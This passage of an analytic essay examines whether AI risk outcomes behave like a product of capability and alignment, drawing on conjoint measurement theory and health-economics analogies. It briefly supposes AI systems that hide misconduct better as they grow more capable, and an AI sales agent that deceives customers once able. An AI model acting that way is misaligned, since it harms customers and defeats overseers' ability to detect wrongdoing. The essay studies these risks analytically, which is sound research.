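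One AI developer multiplies ratings instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the developer's formula, likelihood × severity × observability, which gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64. Such scores have the same weakness as the risk priority numbers that engineers use. The developer also gives a more detailed version:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

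This version adds different kinds of quantities, so someone has to decide how many steps of duration are worth one step of speed.

Experiments can help show whether factors add or multiply. *A General Theory of Polynomial Conjoint Measurement* (Tversky, 1967) compares two psychological theories of performance. One multiplies learning, drive and incentive, and the other multiplies learning by the sum of drive and incentive. If all the values are positive, the two theories predict the same order of performance whenever any one factor stays fixed, so an experimenter has to vary all three to tell them apart. Comparing the same two kinds of formula for hazard, exposure and vulnerability would also require varying all three.

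### A test that needs no numbers

As noted earlier, a ranking of outcomes cannot be used to tell a product of two positive factors from a sum. It can be if alignment can also be zero or negative. Suppose three AI agents keep a firm's accounts. One tries to save the firm money, one pursues something that makes no difference to the firm, and one tries to steal from it. If outcomes for the firm depend on capability times alignment, making each agent more capable should improve the outcome for the first agent, leave it unchanged for the second and worsen it for the third.

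A sum can't produce this reversal. If the outcome is C + A, raising capability from 1 to 2 adds one point whatever the agent's aims are, and rescaling the outcomes without changing their order can't turn that gain into a loss. The same is true of the "capability–control gap" in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. It subtracts the capability of the means of control from the capability of the AI, so it widens as the AI improves, whatever the AI is trying to do.

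Health economists often use a product of this kind to value a treatment. They measure it in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply the time a patient lives by the quality of the patient's health. Miyamoto (1999), in *Quality-Adjusted Life Years (QALY) Utility Models*, points out that people usually prefer a longer life to a shorter one but prefer the shorter life if their health would be bad enough, a pattern he calls sign dependence. Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues (1998), in *The Zero-Condition*, add that health makes no difference to a life of zero further years, just as multiplying by zero removes every difference. Capability plausibly has a zero of this kind too, since a system that can do nothing has the same effect whatever its aims.

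Roskies worked out the conditions for such products in *A measurement axiomatization for an essentially multiplicative representation of two factors* (1965). Chapter 7 of *Foundations of Measurement*, by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, covers products along with other polynomial formulas. When the factors can be positive, zero or negative, the independence condition differs from the one in additive conjoint measurement. A system that is better on one factor must rank higher at every positive level of the other factor, tie at zero and rank lower at every negative level.

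As Miyamoto notes, sign dependence suggests a product but doesn't prove one. The order of outcomes among positively aligned systems must also pass the double cancellation test, because the product is equivalent to a sum for those systems. Suppose the earlier table that failed this test showed outcomes for three systems at three positive levels of alignment. Adding a column for negative alignment, where the stronger systems do more harm, would reverse the order as a product requires, but no product would fit the whole table.

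An experimenter could look for the reversal by telling models of several sizes to help, ignore or undermine a simulated firm. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) used a similar method for other traits, pushing models from six families towards or away from particular tendencies and measuring how far each one moved. Tendencies and capabilities together predicted the models' behaviour better than either did alone. But better prediction doesn't show that the two multiply, and a model told to do harm may not try as hard as one already disposed to.

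### What a product leaves undecided

Even if outcomes follow the product of capability (C) and alignment (A), ranking those outcomes doesn't give "twice as capable" a fixed meaning. Each cell in the table below, which uses invented numbers, shows C × A first and then C² × A². The second number is made negative where A is negative, because squaring alone would turn harm into benefit.

| | A = 3 | A = 1 | A = 0 | A = −2 |
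|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C = 1** | 3 or 9 | 1 or 1 | 0 or 0 | −2 or −4 |
| **C = 2** | 6 or 36 | 2 or 4 | 0 or 0 | −4 or −16 |
| **C = 4** | 12 or 144 | 4 or 16 | 0 or 0 | −8 or −64 |

The middle system is twice as capable as the weakest under the first formula and four times as capable under the second. Both formulas rank the twelve outcomes in the same order, so the ranking is not evidence for either figure.

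Squaring only one factor can change the order. With C × A², the strongest system at A = 1 scores 4 and the weakest at A = 3 scores 9, although the table puts the strongest system ahead. So the ranking contains information about how a given multiple of capability trades off against a given multiple of alignment. According to *Representational Measurement Theory*, a survey by Luce and Suppes, a product of positive factors with enough levels determines the factors except for a separate multiplier for each and a power that both share, which puts each factor on a log-interval scale.

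The ranking constrains negative alignment scores even less than positive ones. Every misaligned system in the table ranks below every aligned one, so changing A = −2 to A = −20 would not change the order. As long as capability is never negative, the ranking can't show that one system is "as misaligned as another is aligned".

Mass is volume times density, and ranking objects by mass alone would fix volume only up to a power. Physicists can settle the exponent because volumes also add when people combine them, whereas capability has no comparable way of adding. Combining volumes preserves equality of mass. If 2 litres of oil weigh as much as 3 litres of a lighter liquid, and 4 litres of oil weigh as much as 6 of the other, then 6 litres of oil weigh as much as 9 of the other. Luce and Suppes show that a law of this kind ties the product to addition, so that physicists can choose the exponent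 that makes volumes add.

Choices between gambles could also determine the exponent, because they depend on the sizes of gains as well as their order. Suppose a patient in good health thinks 10 more years for certain is as good as a coin toss between 25 years and immediate death. Miyamoto and colleagues prove that the product formula holds if and only if health makes no difference when no time remains and such judgements stay the same in every state of health that isn't exactly as bad as death.

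For AI, someone who is indifferent between getting a middling system and tossing a coin for either a strong system or no system would have to remain indifferent at every level of alignment except zero. "Twice as capable" would then mean that a system makes twice as much difference, for better or worse, as an equally aligned rival. That is a ratio scale, but it measures how much the system matters to that person in that use.

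### When the effect of capability is not so simple

Multiplying capability by alignment treats them as separate, but they may change together, sometimes because of how they are defined. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that programmers intend a chess program to win, so one that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned with their intentions. *Safetywashing* discusses a proposal to define alignment as "aimability", meaning how readily people can direct a system towards a goal, regardless of what else it can do.

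Better definitions wouldn't stop capability from affecting a system's aims or conduct. A more capable system may understand its instructions better, or hide misconduct better. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* guesses that, with almost no mitigation, the risk is about 5 per cent for AIs that speed up AI research tenfold and 25 per cent for AIs just able to automate it fully. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) also considers cases in which more capable systems are less biased, or systems of intermediate capability are the most biased. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, larger models behaved more incoherently than smaller ones in several settings, but the effect of size depended on the task.

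These possibilities make the formula less useful for predicting what a more capable system will do, though they don't refute it. If capability rises from 1 to 2 while alignment drops from 3 to 1, the outcome falls from 3 to 2, even though alignment stays positive throughout.

Multiplying capability by alignment fails if added capability helps at first and then does harm while the system's aims stay the same. Miyamoto and colleagues describe a patient in almost intolerable health who wanted to live five more years to see his son graduate. If he welcomes each year until the graduation but doesn't want any year after it, multiplying time by a single value for his health can't represent his preferences. Abellan et al. (2024) study the same challenge to quality-adjusted life years. An AI sales agent whose only aim is sales could follow this pattern. It could earn the firm more as it gets better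 at explaining the product, then drive customers away once it can deceive them.

The zero of alignment is also disputed. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) places models' tendencies on a scale from −3 to +3 and gives each task a lower and an upper limit. Too much of a tendency can be as bad as too little, so zero on this scale isn't necessarily where a model stops helping and starts doing harm. Another way to define zero is the reversal test, which puts it where extra capability makes no difference. That zero isn't arbitrary, though it may fall in a different place for each task.

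Outcomes also depend on deployment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", and *CENTRY* (2026) says that a model's risk can change with the conditions of use. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) counts people's response as a factor in risk, along with hazard, exposure and vulnerability. If deployment only makes a system's effects larger or smaller, a positive multiplier can represent it. But deployment can also change whether the effects are good or bad, which a positive multiplier can't represent. For example, a system that obeys its user helps an honest accountant but harms a thief's victims, and it does more of either as it becomes more capable.

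A claim about whether more capability helps or hurts can avoid all these objections if it is specific enough. For a stated person, task and setting, and with the system's aims held fixed, more capability helps when those aims are clearly good for the person and hurts when they are clearly bad. This claim doesn't require multiplying capability by alignment or assigning numbers to either. Holding the aims fixed addresses the objection about interaction, leaving out borderline cases such as the sales agent avoids the dispute about zero, and stating the setting addresses the objection about deployment.

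Evaluators can test the claim only if they judge the system's aims independently, perhaps from its choices between outcomes. If "good aims" just means aims that make extra capability helpful, the claim is true by definition. Even when the claim is true, it isn't enough to determine whether a strong system with slightly bad aims is more dangerous than a weak system with terrible ones, because that depends on how capability and aims trade off.
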